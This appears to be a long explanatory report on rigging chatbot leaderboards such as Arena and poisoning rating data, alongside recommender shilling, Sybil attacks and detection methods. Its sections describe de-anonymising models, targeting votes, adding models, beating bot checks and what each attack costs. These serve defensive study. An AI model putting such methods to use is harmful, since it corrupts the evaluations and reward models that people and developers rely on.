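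People also bet on the ranking. A listing on Struct describes a market on whether Meta would have the highest Arena score at 11:59 p.m. on December 31, 2025. The market had 429 traders and a volume of $182,000. Any lead or a tie would win. Someone rigging votes for such a bet needs to distort the ranking only at the moment the market settles.

### A bettor's claim

A Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena votes with a script and profited on two prediction markets. People who replied put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. Arena answered that a Python script wouldn't be enough to beat its defences and that attackers may not notice when Arena filters out their votes. It also promised to publish a test in which this kind of attack fails. The Reddit post later disappeared, at Arena's request according to one commenter.

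Both sides' claims are open to doubt. Even if the Reddit user won the bets, the favoured model might have risen without manipulation. Arena described its defences in general terms and apparently did not say that it had found and discarded this person's votes. One commenter, however, thought the post gave enough detail to identify the attack. Arena could resolve the question by removing the suspicious votes and recalculating the ranking for the days the markets settled.

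No better-documented case seems to have become public since. The claim is unproven, but simulations suggest that one determined person could change the top of the ranking if Arena's defences failed to block the votes.

### Recognising the model behind an answer

Hiding models' names protects the ranking only if voters can't guess them. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's family more than 90% of the time. Arena discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name, so the researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise a target model from the words in its answers. For each prompt, they used 50 answers from the target model and 50 from other models. With well-chosen prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models.

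They then simulated an attack using 1.7 million real Arena votes. The simulated attacker voted for the target model when it recognised it and skipped the vote otherwise. Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes but 45,000 interactions, counting each submitted prompt as one interaction. Moving another from fifth to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 interactions. Near the bottom, a model could climb four places with 381 votes and 24,000 interactions.

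Most of an attacker's interactions don't include the target model, because Arena chooses which models appear. With 129 models on the list and two in each comparison, a given model appears about 1.6% of the time. Fleisig and colleagues put the current list at about 300 models. If Arena chose among them evenly, an attacker would need more than 100,000 interactions to get 696 chances to vote for one model.

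The simulation may also understate how conspicuous the attacker would be. Huang and colleagues assume a 5% false positive rate for the classifier. Because the target appears so rarely, the attacker would cast more than 2,000 mistaken votes in 45,000 interactions. The reported 696 votes almost exactly match the number of comparisons in which the target would appear, so the count probably excludes mistaken votes. A model's own developer could avoid these mistakes by logging everything the model writes and checking Arena's answers against the log.

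Huang's team estimates the cost of an attack with a formula:

cost = accounts × price per account + interactions × price per interaction + price of the classifiers

The classifiers in the experiment cost $440. The next table shows the formula applied to the 45,000 interactions. The two account prices are the average for an American text-message check and the lowest for a synthetic identity.

| Arena's rule | Cost of the attack |
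|---|---|
| No limits | $440 |
| 20 interactions per account, with a text-message check at $0.26 | $1,025 |
| 20 interactions per account, with an identity check at $200 | About $450,000 |
| A new prompt for every interaction | $99,000 |

The last row uses the researchers' estimate that training a classifier for each new prompt costs $2.20. For someone hoping to win $15,000, the attack would be worthwhile only under the first two rules.

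Requiring new prompts now offers less protection, because newer classifiers can also identify models from answers to prompts they haven't seen. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, trained one classifier to distinguish 25 models. In a test on real Arena answers from three models, it correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 answers to new prompts.

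### Votes on other models

Min and colleagues also found a way to waste fewer interactions. Bradley-Terry scores depend on one another, so an attacker can help the target by voting in comparisons that don't include it. If the target is just behind a rival, any vote against the rival lowers the rival's score, whichever model it was facing. Less directly, if the target has often beaten a third model, votes for that model make the target's past wins count for more.

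In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 votes cast using the new strategy raised the target by about ten places on average. Voting only for the target gained four places with the same number of interactions. The new strategy gained five or six places even when the target never appeared. In a more realistic test, which used the classifier and a smaller leaderboard of 25 models, the target gained five places on average if the attacker had the past voting records, and three if the attacker could see only the public scores.

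These votes are hard to filter out without losing honest ones too. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote against a model that was expected to win more than 70% of the time. The attack still gained six or seven places, down from nine or ten without the filter. Such a filter would also distort a ranking based on honest votes. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, discarding the other 25% of the votes would make it appear to win every time. It would also be harder to correct the ranking of a new model that early votes had underrated.

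Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, built a stronger detector. They trained a small model to imitate the target, then blended it with its original version to produce answers that resembled the target's to varying degrees. The detector learned to distinguish these imitations from the target's own answers, starting with the easier ones. In tests that paired an answer from the target with one from another model, it picked the target's answer 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A simple word-based classifier scored 71%, 85% and 89%. One of the two answers always came from the target, so these figures don't measure how often the detector would wrongly identify the target on Arena when neither answer came from it.

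The choice of votes mattered more than the detector used to identify the models. Cho and Kim used about 140,000 Arena votes to simulate an attempt to move OpenAI's o3 from fifth place to first. Voting only for o3 took 45,800 interactions. Also voting against the three leading models reduced this to 22,200, although the number of votes rose from 1,618 to 3,066. An attacker who used this second strategy but identified models only by the length of their answers in characters needed 26,400 interactions.

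On average, the new detector needed 19% fewer interactions than earlier ones, but some of those only measured length. Compared with the best earlier detector, it needed 8% fewer interactions to move Llama 4 Scout from 45th place to first, and just as many to move o3 to first. Making answers a little harder to recognise would therefore probably do little to stop vote rigging.

### Honest votes and added models

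An attacker can also change the ranking without casting dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues tested several strategies on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They added as many as 10,000 votes in the voting and prompting attacks, and as many as ten copies of a model in the nomination attacks.

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with scores recalculated each time | Casts whichever vote helps the target most | 20 places |
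| Voting by a simple rule | Votes for the target if it appears, otherwise for the weaker model | 15 places |
| Prompting | Asks questions that suit the target, then votes honestly | 15 places |
| Nomination | Adds copies of a model whose presence helps the target | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Adds copies, then asks questions that suit the target | 45 places |

These are the largest gains for any model. Nomination usually moved a model up one to seven places, and the combined attack moved only nine of the 55 models up by more than ten.

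Attackers can raise a model's rank through their choice of prompts because models have different strengths. In the simulation, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th place to 23rd when the attacker wrote in Croatian, and Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian. The attacker doesn't have to recognise any model, and each vote is a fair judgment of the two answers, so a large group of sincere Hungarian speakers could have the same effect.

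Some of the gains from prompting may be due to luck. Fleisig and colleagues chose the language in which each model ranked highest, accepted languages with as few as 20 votes, and then added copies of those votes. If a model did well in 20 Hungarian comparisons by luck, the copies would repeat that result thousands of times, whereas new Hungarian prompts might produce different results. Consistent with this, the gains tended to be larger for languages with fewer votes. But luck can't easily explain all the gains, because prompts sorted by broad traits such as creativity or mathematics still produced gains of up to 14 places.

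Leaderboards could limit the effect of prompting by giving each type of prompt a set share of the final score. The researchers suggest weighting the types evenly, but this could make small languages a better target. If Hungarian counted as much as English, a few Hungarian votes would have a large effect on the final score. Basing each language's weight on its normal share of use would be safer.

Nomination exploits a link between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates. In one version, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. Suppose 100 voters choose between models A and B, and someone then adds model C.

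| Voters | Ranking before C joins | Ranking after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | A, B | A, C, B |
| 55 | B, A | B, A, C |

Before C joins, B wins by 55 points to 45. Afterwards, A gets two points from each of the 45 voters and one from each of the other 55, for a total of 145. B gets two points from each of the 55 and none from the rest, for a total of 110. A now wins, although no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

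The same thing can happen on a leaderboard. If all 100 people vote on every pair, A wins 145 comparisons, B wins 110 and C wins 45. When every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by their total wins, so A comes first. Including C helps A because C always loses to A but beats B 45% of the time.

The supporters of A could also gain by lying about a model that is already on the list. If they prefer B to C, voting for C whenever the two are compared takes wins away from B. This weakness lets an attacker help a model by voting in comparisons that don't include it.

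### Larger leaderboards and close races

All of these attacks were simulations, and most of the votes came from datasets older or smaller than Arena's current one. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset and found that the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion. Moving a model up two or three places took less than 2% of the total. At that rate, an attacker would need up to 2,000 votes on a leaderboard with 100,000, about the size of Arena's coding and search leaderboards. The text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain there could take 100,000.

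Huang and colleagues needed only 696 false votes to move a model to first place on a leaderboard with 1.7 million votes. That was 0.04% of all the votes, but equal to 3.5% of the 20,071 votes on that model. As with reward models, votes on unrelated items do little to dilute an attack, so the size of the leaderboard matters less than the number of votes on the models involved and the gap between their scores.

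New models are easier targets because they have fewer votes. Suppose a model wins half its comparisons and the other models' scores stay fixed. Raising its score by 10 points would take about 30 false wins if it had 1,000 votes, but about 590 if it had 20,000. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, new and leading models may appear more often than others. This gives them more honest votes sooner, but it also gives an attacker more chances to vote on them.

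When two models are nearly tied, a few honest votes can decide their order. Suppose each has 5,000 votes and wins about half its comparisons, and they are one rating point apart. Removing about 14 of the leader's wins would reverse their order. If those wins were all against the runner-up, about seven would be enough, because each also counts as a loss for the runner-up. The order may therefore depend on which users happened to visit that week.

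A model's rank also depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models could move an unrelated model by up to four places. Of the models they checked, 42% gained at least one place from the presence of a single other model. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced some of these changes, but not all.

To show some of this uncertainty, Arena publishes a range of possible ranks, called the rank spread, beside each model's place. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose margins of error lie entirely above this model's. The worst is the rank the model would have if its true score were at the low end of its margin and every other model's were at the high end. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. For people choosing a model for their business, the spread is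 more useful than the exact rank, since a difference of one or two places may mean nothing. The spread doesn't help people betting on which model will have the highest score, because a tiny lead can decide the payout.

### How developers can gain without rigging votes

Developers can improve their models' positions by choosing what to submit. Arena lets them test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. In 2025, critics argued that this unfairly benefited a few companies, which could test many private versions and withdraw the scores they didn't like. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the critics also objected to unequal access to data, uneven selection of models for comparisons and the unannounced retirement of some models.

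The advantage from testing many versions can come from luck alone. With 1,000 votes, a model's score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested ten identical versions and published the highest score, that score would be about 17 points too high on average. If Arena kept those votes and added 2,000 new ones for the published version, its score would be about 6 points too high on average.

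In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena similarly argued that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive. It defended private testing, planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, and promised to identify retired models clearly. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, published in May 2025, if more than ten models had been in private tests at the same time, a model's score was provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

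Developers can also submit a version designed to win votes, as Meta did in 2025 with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said it would update its policy.

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is stricter. Any score that began with private testing is preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Developers can't stop the test of a public model when the votes go badly, but they can withdraw an unreleased model, and the policy sets no specific limit on how many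 versions they may test.

Hays and colleagues (2026) studied how developers can benefit from submitting copies of their own model. One possible reason is that each extra copy gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. If two identical copies had 1,000 votes each, the higher of their scores would be about 6 points too high on average. Arena lists only models from their original developers, so an attacker would struggle to add copies of a rival's model. But a developer could still release several similar models of its own.

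### What Arena does about vote rigging

Arena's most recent public list of its defences against fraud seems to be in its May 2025 policy. At the time, LMArena used Cloudflare's bot protection, ran a Google reCAPTCHA check on every chat and vote, limited the daily votes from each IP address and removed overused prompts. It also delayed leaderboard updates so that staff could fix problems by hand, a delay that would be especially useful just before a bet settles. The current policy has no such list, so outsiders can't tell which of these measures remain.

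Arena has since added others. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, including the one for answers that reveal a model's identity. The rankings hardly changed, which suggests the votes it had previously missed had little effect on them.

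Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) allows one account per person and bans automated access, paid votes and "false, misleading, excessive, or bad-faith votes". But in its FAQ, Arena invites people to submit as many votes as they like, so an honest enthusiast can't tell how many would be excessive. Publishing a limit would make the rule clearer, but attackers could then stay just below it.

Arena also has to decide how much voting data to publish. In May 2025 LMArena planned to release all the votes behind its public leaderboard, but under the current policy it promises to release only a fraction of them. Full records would let outsiders check claims like the Reddit user's, especially if they showed which votes came from the same account. They would also help attackers, since the attacker in the 25-model simulation gained five places with past voting records and three without them.

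A different scoring formula could make nomination less effective. Fleisig and colleagues tested one based on the harmonic Borda count, in which first place is worth one point, second place half a point and third place a third. In their version, wins by highly ranked models count for more:

weight of a win = (1 − β) + β / rank

Here, rank is the winning model's place in a ranking based on head-to-head results, and β sets the strength of the change. At β = 0.75, a win by the top-ranked model has a weight of 1, while a win by the tenth-ranked model has a weight of 0.325.

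| β | Largest gain from nomination | Average of each model's best gain | Agreement with the normal ranking (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal scoring) | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

The researchers prefer 0.75, which reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average. A setting of 0.5 looks like a better compromise for most leaderboards, because it reduced both figures and changed the ranking less. Elections offer some support for the idea, since Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections and Nauru uses the harmonic version. Political scientists have found the same tactics in both countries, but the tactics seem much less effective in Nauru. Nobody appears to have tested the new formula against false votes on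 a chatbot leaderboard. It could even help someone voting for a model near the top, since that model's wins would count for more.

Rigged votes may now affect automated evaluations as well as the ordinary leaderboard. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEvals, which ranks models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). False votes in that preference data could bias the scores of models that didn't exist when the attacker voted. Recalculating the scores without a false vote removes its effect on the ordinary leaderboard, but not on a reward model already trained on it.

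## What recommender systems learned about fake ratings and fake accounts

Online shops and film sites dealt with fake ratings long before chatbots had thumbs-up buttons. Their recommender systems use people's ratings to suggest other things they might like, which gives anyone selling a book or a film a reason to submit false ones. In a shilling attack, someone adds fake user profiles to raise or lower an item's ratings. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) mentions early abuses at Amazon and eBay, and Sony Pictures' admission in 2001 that it had promoted films with quotes from critics who didn't exist. Two decades of research on shilling make it the closest precedent for attacks on chatbot ratings, although some of the best defences need information that a chatbot company doesn't have.

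### How fake profiles change a recommendation

A nearest-neighbour recommender predicts what someone will think of an item from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, give an example in which an author, Eve, wants a bookshop to recommend her book to Alice. These are some of the profiles, with ratings from 0 to 1. Similarity is the correlation between a profile's ratings and Alice's.

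| Profile | Book 1 | Book 2 | Book 3 | Book 4 | Eve's book | Similarity to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | ? | |
| Real user 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.97 |
| Real user 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Real user 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Fake 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Fake 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

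Without the fake accounts, Alice's nearest neighbour is user 3, who gave Eve's book 0.0, so the system predicts that Alice will hate it. With them, her nearest neighbour is Fake 1 and the prediction is 1.0. Averaging the ratings of the three nearest neighbours doesn't help much. The fake accounts raise that average from 0.13 to 0.67, because the three nearest are then Fake 1, Fake 4 and user 3.

Eve copied other people's ratings exactly, but outsiders can rarely do that, so attackers usually have to invent the rest of the profile. *Re-scale AdaBoost for Attack Detection in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) lists the common ways to do this, most of which researchers had described by 2007.

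| Attack | How the profile rates other items | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random items, with ratings scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average |
| Average | Random items, with ratings scattered around each item's own average | Each item's average, which many sites display |
| Bandwagon | Top ratings for popular items, plus some random items | Which items are popular |
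| Segment | Top ratings for items a chosen audience likes, and the lowest ratings for random others | What that audience likes |

Each profile then gives the target the highest possible rating to promote it, or the lowest to demote it. Promotion is harder in one respect, because the item has to overtake thousands of others to reach a short list of recommendations, while a demoted item only has to drop off the list. But demotion has no effect on people who would never have seen the item anyway. Combining the two can also backfire. Burke and colleagues point out that if Eve's fake profiles gave low ratings to rival books in her genre, the profiles would no longer resemble the readers she wants to reach.

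### What a hundred fake profiles did

Lam and Riedl tested random and average attacks on about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They measured how far the attacks moved the predicted ratings of 22 target films on a five-point scale. They compared the nearest-neighbour method with an item-based one, which looks for films with similar patterns of ratings instead of people with similar tastes.

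| Attack | Change with the user-based method | Change with the item-based method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 random profiles, promoting | +0.50 | +0.03 |
| 25 average profiles, promoting | +1.03 | +0.36 |
| 100 average profiles, promoting | +1.30 | +0.47 |
| 100 average profiles, demoting | −0.96 | −0.36 |
| 100 random profiles, demoting | −0.76 | +0.09 |

The attack changed recommendations more than one would expect from these numbers. Under the user-based method, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films before the attack and about 11 after 100 average profiles had promoted them. Films with few ratings gained the most. Yet the system's average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 points in any test, so overall accuracy would have been as poor a way to detect the attack as it was for poisoned reward models.

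The attack's hundred accounts were only 1.3% of all users, but each one rated every film, so together they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could find such accounts just by counting their ratings. Because a long-standing user was convinced that people were shilling new films, they also searched MovieLens for real attacks, but found no evidence of any.

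Lam and Riedl recommend the item-based method because it resisted their attacks better, but they had adapted those attacks from ones aimed at user-based systems. Burke and colleagues describe a different attack, in which each fake profile gives Eve's book the same rating as the books Alice likes and varies its ratings of the others. In their example, this changes the similarity between Eve's book and Alice's favourite from −0.78 to 0.77. The example assumes Eve knows Alice's tastes, but it shows why an operator shouldn't choose an algorithm only because it resisted attacks designed for another one.

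### Detectors and the attackers' answers

An obvious way to find a fake profile is to check how far its ratings are from everyone else's. A common measure gives extra weight to items with few ratings, which are the easiest to manipulate:

deviation = average over the user's items of |user's rating − item's average| / number of ratings of the item

However, fake ratings also move the average. In the full version of the bookshop example, seven real readers give Eve's book an average of 0.14, and five fake profiles raise this to 0.50. The fakes are now 0.50 away from the average, but so are the two real readers who gave the book 0.0. On that book alone, the measure gives both groups the same score. Attackers can also use the average attack to make their other ratings look normal, and can give the target slightly less than the top rating.

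Another kind of detector compares profiles with each other. A script that produces a hundred profiles from one template tends to make them more alike than real users' profiles are, especially if they all give top ratings to the same popular films. An attacker can reduce the resemblance by adding random noise or raising and lowering a different set of ratings in each profile.

In *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, Mehta and Nejdl (2009) used principal component analysis, which reduces a large table of ratings to a few patterns that explain most of the differences between users. Fake profiles generated the same way vary together, so this method can identify them as a group even when none looks odd alone. In an abstract on the ACM RecSys conference page *Session*, researchers describe attack profiles designed to have little similarity to one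 another, which avoided this kind of detection and still worked. The researchers also argue that some recommender algorithms had seemed robust only because nobody had yet designed an attack for their particular weaknesses.

A detector's success rate against known recipes is therefore a poor guide to how well it will catch someone who has read about it. Simple detectors are still worth running. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) notes that attacks with a fixed recipe are prone to detection, and many attackers won't bother to improve on one.

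### Why counting accounts doesn't count people

All of these attacks need many accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that, except under unrealistic conditions, a system with no trusted authority to vouch for identities can't reliably tell whether many accounts belong to many people or to one. The proof concerns peer-to-peer networks, whose computers deal directly with one another.

Such a network could require each newcomer to do some work, such as solving a puzzle that takes a computer some time. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant could pass as 50 participants. If the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it,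 five dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of fake identities.

A chatbot company is in a better position because it can act as the authority, or rely on phone companies, banks and governments. Douceur's argument about timing still applies, though. An attacker can rent a phone number just long enough to receive one code, then spend the same small budget on the next account. If the company occasionally asked for another code, the attacker would have to keep hundreds of numbers at once, but honest users who had changed their number would have to prove their identity some other way.

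### Defences based on friendships

On social networks, friendships are another source of evidence. Fake accounts can easily befriend each other but may struggle to befriend real people. If so, a large group of fakes will have only a few links to everyone else.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) used this idea to limit the number of fake accounts that an honest account accepts. Each account traces a long route from friend to friend, and one account accepts another if their routes cross. Honest accounts forward routes by a fixed rule, so routes that arrive by the same link leave by the same link. Fake accounts have few links to real people, and their routes merge when they pass through the same one, so the system can cap the number it accepts through each link. In a simulated network of a million people, the cap was about 2,000 fakes per link. A later protocol, SybilLimit, lowered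 the cap to one that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe SybilRank, which produces a list of suspected fake accounts for staff to check. Staff first choose some accounts that they know are real and divide all the "trust" among them. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The process stops after a few rounds, before much trust has passed through the links to fake accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and the accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

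Cao and colleagues tested the ranking method on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Judging by samples that staff inspected, about 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts users had reported. Higher up the list, the share fell quickly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends got good scores.

Fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, typically had many real users as friends. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 660,000 fake accounts and found that more than 70% had no links to other fakes. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, which had about 135,000 links to each other and 9.8 million to real users, or roughly 155 real friends each. Systems like SybilGuard assume that fakes link mostly to each other and have few links to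 real users, but none of the groups on Renren fitted that pattern.

Tuenti accepted new members only by invitation, so every fake began with a link to the account that had invited it. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is why fewer fakes were isolated there than on Renren. They also argue that SybilRank works even when fakes aren't closely connected to each other, as long as they have few links to real users. This argument answers the objection about isolated fakes, but not the one about fakes with 155 real friends.

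SybilRank had mixed results even on Tuenti. When Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) tested it for *Íntegro*, only 43% of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest were fake. The figure may be lower than in the earlier test because attackers had become better at befriending real people, which *Íntegro* estimates could cost $26 or less per thousand friends, or because the two teams prepared the data differently. Boshmaf and colleagues' own system first predicts which real users are likely to accept friend requests from fake accounts, then gives those users' links less weight. Of the 20,000 accounts it ranked lowest, 95% were fake.

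Renren had more success detecting fake accounts by their behaviour than by looking for groups of friends. Real people accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users. A detector that combined this acceptance rate with the number of requests an account sent and the links among its friends caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes how Facebook researchers later used people's responses to friend requests to find new fake accounts. These responses are useful for detection because attackers have much less control over them than over what a fake account does.

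### What identity checks cost each side

Most chatbot companies have no friendship network to analyse, so they have to make accounts harder to create or limit what each one can do. An IP address is weak evidence of identity because, as Yu and colleagues explain, attackers can steal addresses or take over thousands of other people's computers. They can also get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, by copying it onto their own website and having visitors solve it.

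Proof of personhood is a stronger check that each account belongs to a different living person. It could use official documents, biometric scans or in-person meetings. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes this kind of trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate fake identities completely, but warns that it normally requires manual or in-person checks. The certifying authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

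| Check | What it adds to the attacker's cost | What it costs an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| Login | An email address and a script for each account | A little time, and the ability to rate anonymously |
| Phone code | Usually well under a dollar per account | Privacy, and access for people without a suitable number |
| Payment | The fee for each account, unless the attacker can resell it | The fee, which excludes people who can't or won't pay |
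| Rate limit | More accounts for the same number of ratings | Nothing for most people, but lost influence for frequent raters |
| Proof of personhood | A recruited person, or a stolen or forged identity, for each account | Privacy, effort and possible exclusion |

A rate limit multiplies the cost of passing the other checks because an attacker needs more accounts to submit the same number of ratings. In the earlier example, an attacker submitted 20 ratings from each of 200 accounts. With a limit of five ratings per account, the same attack would need 800 accounts. Its cost would rise from $52 to $208 with American phone checks, and from $20,000 to $80,000 with $100 subscriptions. If accounts are free, the limit only adds the work of creating more.

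Low limits on ratings should inconvenience few honest users, since most people rarely rate anything. Counting only subscribers' ratings would cost those users nothing extra, but it would train the model on the preferences of people who can afford a subscription. Proof of personhood wouldn't stop brigading, because the participants are real people who might each use one genuine account.

### What carries over to chatbots

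The rating detectors are hard to apply to chatbots mainly because users seldom rate the same thing. In Lam and Riedl's data, the average film had almost 300 ratings. A chatbot writes a new answer to each prompt, and often only one person sees it. That leaves no average to compare a rating with, and two users may have rated no answers in common, in which case a detector can't measure how similar their ratings are.

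A company could group answers by topic and compare people's ratings within each group, or compare each rating with a reward model's prediction. Both methods can mistake honest disagreement for fraud. For example, someone who asks unusually hard questions will probably get worse answers and give more thumbs-down ratings. A reward model trained on false ratings may also treat them as normal.

Attackers also need less camouflage on a chatbot. In a nearest-neighbour recommender, an account that has rated only one film has nothing in common with other users, so it doesn't affect their recommendations. Shilling attacks therefore need many invented ratings, which most detectors look for. A reward model typically learns from each rating without considering what else the account has rated, so an attacker can spread ratings over many accounts. Each account then submits only a few, which leaves little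 for a detector to compare.

Friendship-based defences carry over even less well. A real person normally has some real friends on a social network, but chatbot users usually have none on the service. The company could link accounts that share a payment card, a device or an invitation, but an honest user may have no such links, so their absence would be weak evidence that an account is fake.

Lam and Riedl's advice about new and obscure items is more useful. They suggest getting some ratings from trusted people, so that the first few strangers can't decide the result. A chatbot company could do the same for rarely discussed topics and languages with few speakers.

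Fake ratings can do wider damage to a chatbot than to a film site. A film site's operator who finds a group of fake profiles can see which film they were promoting and recalculate its score. False ratings of a chatbot's answers about one software library may change its advice about similar libraries, so its operator has to test questions that the fake accounts never asked.

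## Finding dishonest raters and coordinated campaigns

Chatbot users rarely rate the same answers, so companies can't rely on most of the detectors built for shilling attacks and have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. A sensible procedure has five steps:

1. Keep records that link each rating to an account and to what the user saw.
2. Test each account that has submitted enough ratings.
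3. Look for accounts that act together, and test their ratings as a group.
4. Have people review the accounts and groups that fail.
5. Exclude the false ratings, and decide separately whether to ban anyone.

Platforms that block bots still need to look for dishonest raters, because bots can get through. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes an October 2024 test in which a script sent 100 prompts to the live Chatbot Arena and submitted a vote, getting past both Cloudflare's bot protection and Google's reCAPTCHA.

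### Records to keep

For each rating, an operator needs the time, the prompt, the answers, their order on the screen and a code for the account. For each account, it needs the creation date and similar codes for the devices, networks and payment cards used. The codes don't have to reveal anyone's name. But if the operator removes every link between ratings and accounts to protect privacy, it can only judge ratings one at a time.

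The order of the answers matters because honest raters may favour one position. In May 2026 Arena reported that votes from a new type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and it began correcting for this. An operator that hadn't recorded the order might mistake such a bias for manipulation.

### Comparing one rater with the crowd

Chiang and colleagues published Arena's test for unusual voters in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). It compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models. A vote for the first model counts as 0 and a vote for the second as 1, and each new vote gets a p-value, which is low if the vote is unusual:

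p = (1 + earlier votes at least as high as this one) / (1 + all earlier votes on the pair)

Suppose 9 of the 99 people who have compared models A and B preferred B. A new vote for B gets a p-value of (1 + 9)/(1 + 99), or 0.10, while a new vote for A gets (1 + 99)/(1 + 99), or 1.

One unusual vote means little, so the test combines a user's p-values by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

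M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … )

Each vote for B adds 4.6 to M, and each vote for A adds nothing. The test checks M at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that users can't predict a check and vote honestly just before it. It flags the user if M is above a threshold that depends on the number of votes and on α, the chance of a false alarm the operator will accept. With α at 10%, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. A user who had voted for B in eight of ten comparisons like this one would score 36.8 and be flagged, while a user with seven such votes would score 32.2 and pass.

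Under the formula, a vote for the first model always gets a p-value of 1, however unpopular that model is, so such votes can never make a user look suspicious. An operator can fix this by running the test again with the two codes swapped.

The test is also poor at detecting vote rigging between strong models. Suppose an attacker always votes for a model that normally wins 40% of its comparisons. Each vote adds only 1.83, so the total after 100 votes is 183, below the threshold of 243. The attacker would exceed the threshold only if the model normally won less than about 30% of the time.

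Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. The results are in the full version of *Chatbot Arena*:

| Setting | Anomalous users flagged | Ordinary users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| α = 10% | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| α = 30% | 21 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but this seems to be the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). At that setting, the test found only 52% of the anomalous users. Most of the users it missed behaved oddly only some of the time.

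Most users also vote too seldom for the test to work. By January 2024, Arena had about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 users, an average of 2.7 each. Someone with three equally unusual votes would fail the test only if each vote was for a model that wins about 8% of the time or less.

LMArena still listed this test among its safeguards in May 2025. *SciArena* (2025), a platform that compares models on questions about scientific literature, also adopted it. In September 2025, LMArena added a filter for anomalous voters, whom it described as people whose votes are arbitrary. Such a filter may miss an attacker who votes carefully, even if it removes careless voters.

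### Hidden test questions and estimates of reliability

An operator can also mix in comparisons whose answers it already knows. If it gives a rater ten of these and requires at least seven correct answers, someone who clicks at random would fail 83% of the time, while an honest rater who is right 90% of the time would fail only 1.3%. Ju and colleagues used a simpler version with paid crowdworkers, hiding one conversation with a known answer in each assignment and discarding all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

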